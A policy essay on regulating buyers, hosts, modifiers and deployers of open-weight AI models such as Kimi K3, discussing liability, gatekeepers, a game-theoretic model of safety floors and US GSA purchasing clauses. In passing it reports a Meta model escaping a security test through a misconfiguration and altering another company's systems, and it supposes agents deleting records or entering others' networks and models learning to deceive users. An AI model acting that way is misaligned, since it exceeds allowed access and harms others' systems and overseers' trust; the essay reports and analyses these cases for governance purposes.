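# Regulating the buyers and deployers of AI when model weights are freely available

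## Open model weights and the chain of companies that use them

Rules on artificial intelligence can apply to the organisations that create models or to those that buy, build on or deploy them. When a model stays on its maker's servers, rules on the maker achieve a lot, because the maker can monitor how customers use the model and can switch it off. Some makers, however, publish the finished model as a file that anyone may copy, and after that they can neither supervise it nor take it back. Governments, companies and scholars have responded by proposing demand-side levers, which are rules that place duties on those who buy, build on, run or use the model.

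A model's file holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour by setting how much it attends to different parts of its input. Kimi K3, a Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 debate, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026).

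A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its code and training data are public. A fully open release would add the training code and the data, or at least a recipe for the data, so that outsiders could rebuild the model. Very few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable "open" releases, and none includes the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

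The weights matter most to a regulator because anyone who has them can retrain the model for a new purpose without the original data. Licences formally restrict some of this. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with its developer. But licences are effective only if they are enforced, and Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

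### From developer to end user

Each party that handles a model's weights controls different things. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI is the developer of Kimi K2.5, an older relative of Kimi K3. Moonshot trained the model, chose the training data, decided which requests the model should learn to refuse, wrote the licence and decided to publish the weights. Repositories such as Hugging Face store model weights for download. A repository can delist a model but cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

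In March 2026, the American company Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model, Composer 2, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Cursor is therefore a modifier, meaning anyone who changes another party's model, for example by training it further. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that a second American company, Fireworks, supplied computing infrastructure to run a Chinese open model while Cursor trained it. Fireworks is a host, a term that covers both companies that run a model on their own machines for customers and repositories that store the weights.

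Cursor is an integrator too, because it built the model into a product. An integrator decides which data the model can access, which tools it can operate, and what filters apply between the model and the user. A software company that gives Composer to its staff is a deployer. It uses the system in its own work and chooses the tasks, the permissions and how much people check the output. The programmer is the end user and controls little beyond the request. An organisation that buys an AI system and sets terms for its suppliers, as public bodies often do, is also a procurer.

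Firms seldom keep to one role. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, the defaults for all its engineers through its own gateway and cut its AI spending by almost half, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). That makes Coinbase a deployer and, because it built the gateway, also an integrator. Modifiers are the hardest group to count. According to 观察者网, only 10% of AI developers in a survey of American enterprises trained models further in 2026, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Yet Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. A duty on everyone who uploads an altered model would therefore cover far more people than a duty on commercial modifiers, which would apply to a few specialist firms.

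A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over how others in this chain use the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the powers it loses. The developer can no longer monitor what people do with the model, filter requests and answers, ban users, or withdraw the model. It can publish a corrected version when someone finds a weakness, but nobody who holds the old file has to install it. The weights do retain the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove it.

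Buyers value much of this because, as AISI also notes, an organisation that runs the weights privately sends no data back to the provider and gets a stable base that no provider can change or discontinue. That permanence protects a business from losing its supplier, but it also prevents the provider from recalling a dangerous model when a regulator wants it to. Moonshot keeps the usual powers over customers who use Kimi through its own paid service, but it would lose those powers if the customers moved to another host or ran the model on their own machines.

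### How good the free models are, and who uses them

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models it had tested through most of 2025. If the gap were years, controls on a handful of leading developers would cover nearly all the serious risk. AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the strongest closed models of four months earlier. It also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and its networks have no active defenders. It may also have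 slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American government counterpart, CAISI, published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. In an attack on a simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders, though it finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. Given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The difference is smaller in practice, because the testers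 had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards were in place and did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Later estimates vary with what is measured. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Barry explains the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It differs from AISI's measure, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has grown. On general ability, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags are counted from the public release of closed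 models, and laboratories may have had equally strong models in private for longer. Still, a control that binds only the makers of the strongest closed models seems to give regulators a few months before a comparable model is free to download.

The number of businesses that use open-weight models is harder to determine because the available figures measure different things. Much of the data is in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

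The broadest survey of large buyers is *2026* (2026), the annual report of Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, a leading maker of closed models. It covers nearly 400 American enterprise decision-makers. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, reports that in the year to September 2026, open models rose from 11% to 19% of these enterprises' token use but fell from 6% to 4% of their spending on models. These trends are consistent with average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open models, and Kimi alone accounted for 61%.

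Open-weight models have higher shares on services that pass requests to many different models. On the gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel, they processed 56% of production tokens in August 2026 and accounted for 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). People who choose such a service are probably more inclined than most to shop around, which would inflate the figure. Payment records suggest lower use. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian found that 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses on the payments platform Ramp, and 3.6% of all its businesses, pay for services that offer open models. Kharazian thinks real adoption is lower because some of those businesses may use only the closed models that these services also offer. However, the count would miss firms that download weights and run them on their own computers.

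Together, the figures suggest that a minority of firms use open-weight models heavily. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that these models are still far from the norm in large companies, though many are experimenting with them, and that uptake is higher in highly regulated industries. Firms in those industries already answer to a supervisor, which matters for regulating buyers and deployers. Because prices are low, the open-weight market handles a fifth of the tokens for a twenty-fifth of the money, which leaves little revenue to pay for audits or damages.

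### The dispute of summer 2026

In August 2026 the White House settled on a framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Companies can choose to submit closed models to the government before release, and officials examine them under agreed security terms. The administration did not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that, under one provision, nothing in the framework may be read as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist interviewed by Axios, called the limits on Chinese models a separate "access and procurement fight". Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through the government's own purchasing, and a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. Officials have also suggested limits on companies that host Chinese models.

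Talk of such limits had already prompted an industry campaign. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or small firm build on advanced AI without training its own, that they keep a few suppliers from locking customers in, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses. They concede that developers lose control of the weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". To address that risk, they propose more outside scrutiny and protections that respond to real and demonstrated harms. Signatories also have commercial interests at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that a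 chip company gains from every additional model that needs chips, while a laboratory that sells access to a proprietary model does not. OpenAI sells such access but also signed the letter.

Anthropic did not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his own position on the company's website in late July. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls the harmless ones a public good, but wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter about who gains from wide access. He suspects that a capable model could help an attacker make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence takes years to roll out, and he wants testing to settle such questions case by case. He accepts that the tests would have to be global, with China taking part, and thinks this is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

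MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and would ban models that fail. MacCarthy's best example is a pair of Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got out of a security test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the successor from the same scrutiny. MacCarthy answers the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards by saying that people can remove a closed model's too. This answer is weak because the developer of a closed model can still watch for the attempt and cut off the customer. MacCarthy has a stronger answer to the complaint that bans bind only the law-abiding, which is that a ban would push a dangerous model out of ordinary commerce even if some criminals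 kept their copies.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should fund safer American open models and favour them in its purchasing, because a ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones.

These positions rest on a disagreement about which danger matters. Amodei writes that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If the danger is deliberate attack, the same objection applies to most duties on buyers and deployers. MacCarthy also worries about ordinary use, such as a company's own AI agent accidentally getting into somebody else's network. The company that set up the agent is an obvious party to regulate for that kind of accident, and it makes little difference whether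 the developer is in California or Beijing.

### Three tests for a lever

Any demand-side lever therefore has to pass three tests, and it can pass two and still achieve little.

1. Can the rule reach the party? A court or regulator needs a name, an address and jurisdiction. Coinbase has all of these in the United States. An anonymous person who downloaded Kimi K3 in July does not.

2. Can that party reduce the risk? A deployer can keep an agent away from payment systems, or have a person approve what it does. It cannot inspect training data that the developer never published, and a rule that makes it vouch for that data will produce signatures and little safety.

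3. Will the party comply? That depends on what compliance costs, how likely the authorities are to notice a breach, what the party stands to lose, and how easily it can switch to a supplier outside the rule.

A leak is a way for people to keep using a model without the rule reaching them or reducing the risk. Trying to close one leak can open another. For example, extending a duty from large deployers to everyone who alters a model would cover the people behind those 100,000 Qwen derivatives, many of whom a regulator could not find and few of whom could pay for a safety test.

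## Which party should carry the duty: the economic arguments

More than one party can pass all three tests for the same accident. Suppose an insurance company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers and pays an integrator to connect it to the claims database, and the resulting agent deletes thousands of records. A court could reach either company, and either could have prevented the loss. Since the 1970s, economists and legal scholars have developed theories about who should pay in such cases, and when the threat of having to pay is so weak that a regulator should set rules beforehand.

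### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should focus less on fault and place liability on whichever party could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Economists call that party the cheapest cost avoider. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe the aim as minimizing the sum of three costs: the cost of injuries and efforts to prevent them, the cost of spreading the losses, and the cost of running the system.

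The company that set the agent's permissions is the cheapest cost avoider for the deleted records, because withholding the right to delete takes a few minutes. Moonshot, the model's developer, would have had to train a model that never issues a mistaken delete command in anyone's database, which is far harder.

When the harm is deliberate, the cheapest cost avoider is instead the developer, but only until it releases the weights. If somebody uses Kimi K3 to plan a biological attack, there may be no insurer or integrator involved. Before release, Moonshot could have tested for that ability, trained the model on less biology data or kept the weights private. After release, it can do none of this for the copies in circulation, and anyone else who might intervene, such as a host or a laboratory supplier, can probably do less at a higher cost.

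Faults that arise in training are also a reason to place the duty on the developer. If a model writes insecure code in rare circumstances, every deployer that wants to find the flaw has to run much the same tests, whereas the developer could run them once for everybody.

Calabresi's test works best when one party's care can replace another's. If a deployer's tight permissions fully made up for a developer's careless training, requiring care from both would be wasteful. With freely available models, however, the two parties' precautions often depend on each other. To choose sensibly which actions need a person's approval, a deployer must know what the model tends to get wrong, and the developer is best placed to find that out. Putting the whole duty on either party would leave some of these precautions untaken.

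### Liability or regulation

Once a government has chosen which party should carry the duty, it must choose between liability and regulation. Liability makes the party pay after it has caused harm. Regulation tells the party what to do beforehand and penalizes violations even if no harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

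Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that may have to pay, so it works well when that party understands the risk better than officials do. A deployer knows which databases its agent can open, but it probably does not know how well the model can break into a network. The British and American testing institutes had measured this for Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. This difference in knowledge is a reason to use liability for the way a company uses a model and regulation for the dangers of the model itself.

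Ability to pay matters because a company has little reason to guard against damage that exceeds its assets. Coinbase could pay for a serious accident, but many small modifiers are judgment-proof, meaning they own too little for the threat of damages to deter them. Some parties are also more likely than others to escape a lawsuit. A customer whose bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong account knows whom to sue, but a hospital that loses its files in an AI-assisted attack may never learn who attacked it, let alone which model the attacker used or who removed the model's safeguards.

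Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to check companies that have done no harm. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* compares regulation with negligence, the rule that people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under negligence, courts examine conduct only when harm occurs, so they handle fewer cases than a regulator and can examine each more closely. The saving is large when thousands of companies deploy a model and few of them have accidents.

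These conditions favour liability for ordinary accidents at established businesses and regulation for rare and very large harms. In an earlier draft of the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In most real cases, some conditions favour liability and others favour regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that neither method alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack information and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. It is therefore generally better to use both.

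Liability fails against an anonymous attacker who uses a freely available model, because nobody can find the attacker. Shavell's conditions call for regulation in this case, but a regulator cannot inspect someone it cannot find either. The regulation therefore has to fall on someone other than the user, either the developer before release or a company whose help the attacker needs.

### Enforcement through third parties

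Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly benefit from but might be able to prevent. Accountants and lawyers can be liable for their clients' frauds, and legislators had proposed sanctions on employers who hire people without the right to work. Such gatekeepers can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant who refuses to sign a company's accounts makes it much harder to defraud investors.

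In the market for free models, hosts, cloud companies and large buyers that set terms for their suppliers could act as gatekeepers. Their power depends on how much the wrongdoer needs them. Few people own machines that can run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of its users have to rent computing power or buy access from a host. A small model runs on an office computer, and its user needs no one's cooperation after downloading it. Gatekeepers therefore have the most influence over the use of the largest models, at least until hardware gets cheaper or developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

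*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) warns that such duties are hard to justify even where gatekeepers have real power. The duties supplement direct penalties on wrongdoers, so they are worthwhile only if the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. When a known American company misuses a model, the state can fine that company, and requiring its host to monitor it may raise costs without deterring much more misuse. The duty is more useful when the user is abroad or anonymous, although such users can also move to a foreign host.

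Governments already use large firms in this way. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and to pressure or punish those that break the law. This helps regulators with small budgets, but poorly designed rules can give the enforcing firm broad, unaccountable authority. Companies that host open models have a particular reason to be heavy-handed, because they charge so little. If a single bad customer could bring a large fine, their cheapest response is to turn away anyone who looks doubtful, including legitimate security researchers.

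### Regulating uses or developers

Buytaert (2026), the founder of the free website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* for dividing duties among everyone who handles the model. Developers would answer for testing and release, repositories for showing where a model came from and keeping its files intact, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify that cars meet government standards, drivers pass a test, and bars need a licence. In many American states, a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody.

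Buytaert would let a government block the release of weights only with clear evidence both that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected one eventually would.

Control is a good guide to who could have prevented a harm, but it does not settle how to divide liability when several parties could have done so. Calabresi's question about cost helps with that division. Control can also mislead a court that looks only at the moment of the accident. Moonshot has no control over a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but it gave up that control by choice. If responsibility followed present control, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing its weights. Buytaert avoids this problem by holding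 developers responsible for their decisions about testing and release.

Governments can also enforce rules against deployers, which is a practical reason to start with them. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish the few countries where companies develop leading models from the many where companies only use them. A country in the second group can penalise a local deployer without help from abroad. Hacker and colleagues expect the market for AI applications to be less concentrated than the market for the underlying models, so that no small group of very large companies can outspend the regulator. Companies that comply will also want their competitors to comply. However, Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot reduce every risk, and they want countries in the second group to jointly influence developers through international technical standards.

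In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules on uses should come first for the most advanced systems. They point out that some of the worst risks arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users can seldom detect the problem and may be the victims. Legislators would also have to foresee dangerous uses, and new ones keep emerging.

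Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules on AI uses to cost more than supporters of those rules think, because the rules cover so many people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions that materially affect someone's access to work, banking, insurance and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a strong argument against HB 1709, but a narrower law could cover only the final decision to hire someone or refuse a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such documents could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans.

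They would instead regulate large developers as companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such a threshold covers a few rich firms, exempts start-ups and needs less updating than a definition of a dangerous model. Regulating the company also lets officials examine matters beyond its models, such as how it guards its secrets or screens its staff.

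Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their proposal has a gap where freely available models are concerned. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, rules on the largest firms will still be necessary but may not be enough. For the remaining risk, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They favour heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. In 2025 they treated this spread as a possible future. It is much closer now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on hacking tests, and an American rule on large developers could hardly bind Moonshot.

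### A weak rule on one party can backfire

So far the arguments treat each party's effort as fixed, but a rule on one company can change what another does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between two companies. A developer moves first and brings a product's safety to a level β₀. A specialist, which adapts the model to a particular field, then raises it to a final level β₁. The product earns rβ₁, so safer products sell for more. The developer receives a share δ of that revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Their profits are:

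- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each company's cost of safety work is a constant, c₀ or c₁, times the square of its effort. Doubling the effort therefore quadruples the cost, and two companies that share the work spend less in total than one that does it alone. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

If r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and the companies split revenue equally (δ = 1/2), each earns 0.5 per extra unit of safety. Each adds effort until its marginal cost reaches 0.5, which happens at an effort of 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

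Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist would earn 0.245 and spend 0.2401, a tiny profit but better than quitting. The developer would spend nothing and earn 0.245, more than it made before. It therefore cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0, and final safety falls to 0.49.

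A drop of 0.01 is small, but the same formulas give a larger drop for weaker rules. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop work, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers final safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. In their version of the 0.49 example, the companies also renegotiate the revenue split, which raises the developer's share to almost 88%, and final safety is again 0.49.

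A much stricter floor on the specialist alone does raise safety. At a floor of 1, the developer contributes about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from quitting, so the specialist only breaks even and the developer keeps all the profit.

Minimum safety levels for both companies work better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25, more than it earned without rules. A promise between them could not have achieved this, because if the developer had put in 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would have stopped at 0.75 and the developer would have kept only 0.125. The rules prevent the specialist from stopping short, which gives companies a reason to want regulation that binds their partners too.

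### When the developer earns nothing from the product

The insurer that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers pays Moonshot nothing, so δ = 0 for that product. The theorem of Laufer and colleagues does not cover this case. The analysis below extends their model and is not one of their results.

With δ = 0 the developer's profit is −β₀², so it does no safety work. The specialist keeps all the revenue, and its profit is β₁ − β₁². Without a floor, it chooses safety of 0.50 and earns 0.25. A floor of 0.49 now changes nothing instead of backfiring, because the developer has no effort left to withdraw. Any floor between 0.5 and 1 raises safety to the required level at the specialist's expense. At 0.8 the specialist still earns 0.16, at 1 it breaks even, and above 1 it quits.

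| Developer's share of revenue | Required safety | Developer's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half | Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Half | Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Half | Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
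| None | Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| None | Specialist 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| None | Specialist above 1 | 0 | No product | 0 | 0 |

This removes one objection to regulating the companies that build on free models, and it also makes a rule on the developer harder to design. In the model, a developer that earns nothing would release nothing if it had to meet even a small safety requirement. Real developers also publish to gain a reputation or attract customers, so they would probably tolerate some testing costs, but perhaps not very high ones.

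The assumption that δ = 0 fits a customer who downloads the weights and runs them privately, but not Moonshot's whole business. Moonshot also has its own paying customers, and the agreements its licence requires of large hosts may bring in money. All these customers use the same weights, so any safety work Moonshot does for the paying ones also benefits those who pay nothing. Its average share is therefore above zero, though it may be low because rival hosts that offer the same weights limit what Moonshot can charge. Laufer and colleagues do not estimate δ for any company.

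The result changes gradually as δ rises above zero. With a share of 10%, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire, and they lower safety by at most 0.025. With an equal split, the largest loss is 0.125. A small hosting business would therefore bring the problem back only on a small scale. A regulator can avoid it by setting the floor above the level of safety the market already delivers, but needs to know that level to do so.

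The model leaves out several things that matter for open weights. It assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that buyers pay more for safety. It also lets the specialist add to the developer's safety work but never undo it, whereas anyone who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and still found floors that backfired. In other examples, with a rule on the specialist alone, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist. A publisher that wants to top the capability rankings has the same incentive.

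### Three ways to deal with modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines people who modify existing models, including those who build software around a model to extend what it can do. Further training typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and it can weaken a model's safeguards even when the modifier uses harmless data and does not intend to weaken them. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

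They compare three options, which governments can combine:

- **Regulate the modifiers.** The regulator can act directly against someone who makes a model more dangerous. But modifiers are numerous and varied, small ones may leave the market or ignore the rules, and many lack the information to judge what they have changed.
- **Make the original developer guard against modification.** This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on checks that several developers already carry out. But no developer can foresee every change, and the regulator may have no power over a modifier who causes trouble. A developer could even set up a subsidiary to do the further training that the rules forbid it to do.
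- **Add no new regulation, but clarify liability or publish voluntary guidance.** This is cheap and avoids rules against risks that never materialise. But victims may struggle to prove carelessness, and small modifiers may ignore the guidance.

Williams and colleagues draw on other industries for ways to regulate modifiers. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wingtips to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just the new part. Minor changes face lighter checks, while a fundamental redesign may need approval as a new aircraft. A maker of generic drugs has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, for instance in active ingredient, dose and strength. Similarly, a modifier of an AI model might have to show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the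 original model.

Both comparisons depend on an approved original. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before anyone alters it, and drug regulators have a tested medicine to compare with the generic. Someone who modifies a freely available model may have no such baseline. Showing that a new version is as safe as the original means little if nobody has established that the original is safe. A government that wanted to borrow either approach would first have to test the base model or require the developer to test it.

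This is one reason to keep duties on developers, and Williams and colleagues expect such duties to be necessary. Developers generally have the money and expertise to reduce risks, and regulating them does not require officials to supervise thousands of modifiers. Williams and colleagues want developers to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks, and to add safeguards where feasible. They admit that many possible duties are impractical for open models. The rest mostly apply before release, while the developer still controls the weights. A developer can test dangerous modifications itself, leave a margin for further improvement when it judges a model's abilities, and document which changes are likely to be risky.

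Williams and colleagues would impose duties on modifiers only after evidence that guidance and duties on developers are falling short. They suggest a narrow rule that would apply if the law already covered the original model and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe that the change might create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against it. Requiring that the law already cover the original model keeps the rule from covering every small project, but it also makes the modifier's duty depend on the developer's. If a country's law did not cover Moonshot's Kimi models, the rule would not apply to Cursor, however it retrained them.

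## Government purchasing rules and how they pass down to suppliers

A government with no legal power over Moonshot can still refuse to buy products that contain Moonshot's models. It can also tell its suppliers how to choose, run and document a model. Purchasing rules do well on two of the three tests, because the government knows who its suppliers are and they lose business if they break the terms. The third test, whether those suppliers can reduce the risk, depends on what the terms require.

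### How a purchase condition works

The leading example is clause 552.239-7001 of the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other federal agencies order from. *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns* (Ramish and Colson, 2026) calls it the first federal purchasing clause specifically about AI systems. GSA wrote three versions in 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), has all the usual parts of a purchase condition.

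GSA's March draft required the clause in any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase GSA did not define. The company that signs with the government, called the prime contractor, makes promises about its own conduct, such as never training models on government data. The March draft also made it responsible for every "service provider", meaning anyone who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system, including companies that have no contract with the government.

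A prime contractor can keep a promise about other companies only if it can make them cooperate, which it does through a flow-down clause. This is a contract term that a supplier must also impose on its own suppliers. If a supplier breaks the term, the prime contractor can sue the supplier, and the government can penalize the prime contractor. This works as long as each company in the chain has a contract with the next.

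Under the March draft, a contractor had 30 days after winning the contract to name every AI system it used. The government could run its own automated tests at any time without revealing the tests, and the contractor had to provide the tools for running them. If a system uses an open-weight model, an agency can also download and test the model without the contractor's help, although this does not test the finished product.

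The draft's penalties were suspension and termination. Its "Unbiased AI Principles" required truthful and politically neutral answers, and if the government ended a contract because the contractor had broken them, the contractor also owed the reasonable cost of removing the system.

GSA can add a clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. The law firm Bradley (2026) explained that companies with existing GSA contracts would have 60 days to accept the March terms or risk losing their contracts. An agency and a contractor could revise the terms on data, privacy and notice of changes when the agency placed an order, but they could not revise the ban on foreign AI.

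Much of the draft came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. GSA took its definition of American AI from OMB memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI. The draft also required contractors to supply information for the impact assessments that agencies must complete under memorandum M-25-21, on using AI. The neutrality rules came from a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), OMB followed up on the order in December 2025 with disclosure duties for AI contractors.

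According to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*, that guidance requires agencies to request at least the acceptable-use policy and the model, system or data cards, which describe a model and its limits. A company that downloads a model can often download these documents too, so it can satisfy the agency without contacting the developer. However, the developer has not promised the company that the documents are accurate.

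Purchase terms can also call for less caution, if that is what the buyer wants. The March and June drafts prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests because of a supplier's own discretionary policies, though neither required anyone to retrain a model. A contractor that had put its own safety filter around a downloaded model might therefore have had to switch the filter off for government users, but could have left in place any refusals trained into the weights.

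### Three versions of the GSA clause

The March draft allowed only "American AI Systems", meaning systems developed and produced in the United States. It prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* pointed out that this included open-source model components from abroad. The draft would have excluded a product built on Kimi, as well as an American model that relied on a harmless piece of free AI software from Canada.

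GSA replaced the ban in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that contractors would have had to "maximize" their use of large language models (LLMs) that met certain criteria. A US company had to develop, manage and operate the model, and no foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of government data. Companies under the influence of adversary governments could not develop or operate the model's core parts. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, were acceptable if they created no security risk or foreign control. This would have given contractors more freedom, but they would have had to assess and document the risk of each foreign component.

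The June draft also divided suppliers into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. Crowell & Moring summarize them:

- A developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- A system operator hosts and runs it.
- A system integrator configures it for a particular use.
- A service provider delivers the finished product to government users.

A company with several roles would have received several clauses. Instead of using flow-down, a prime contractor could collect attestations, which are signed statements from suppliers that they had met the requirements.

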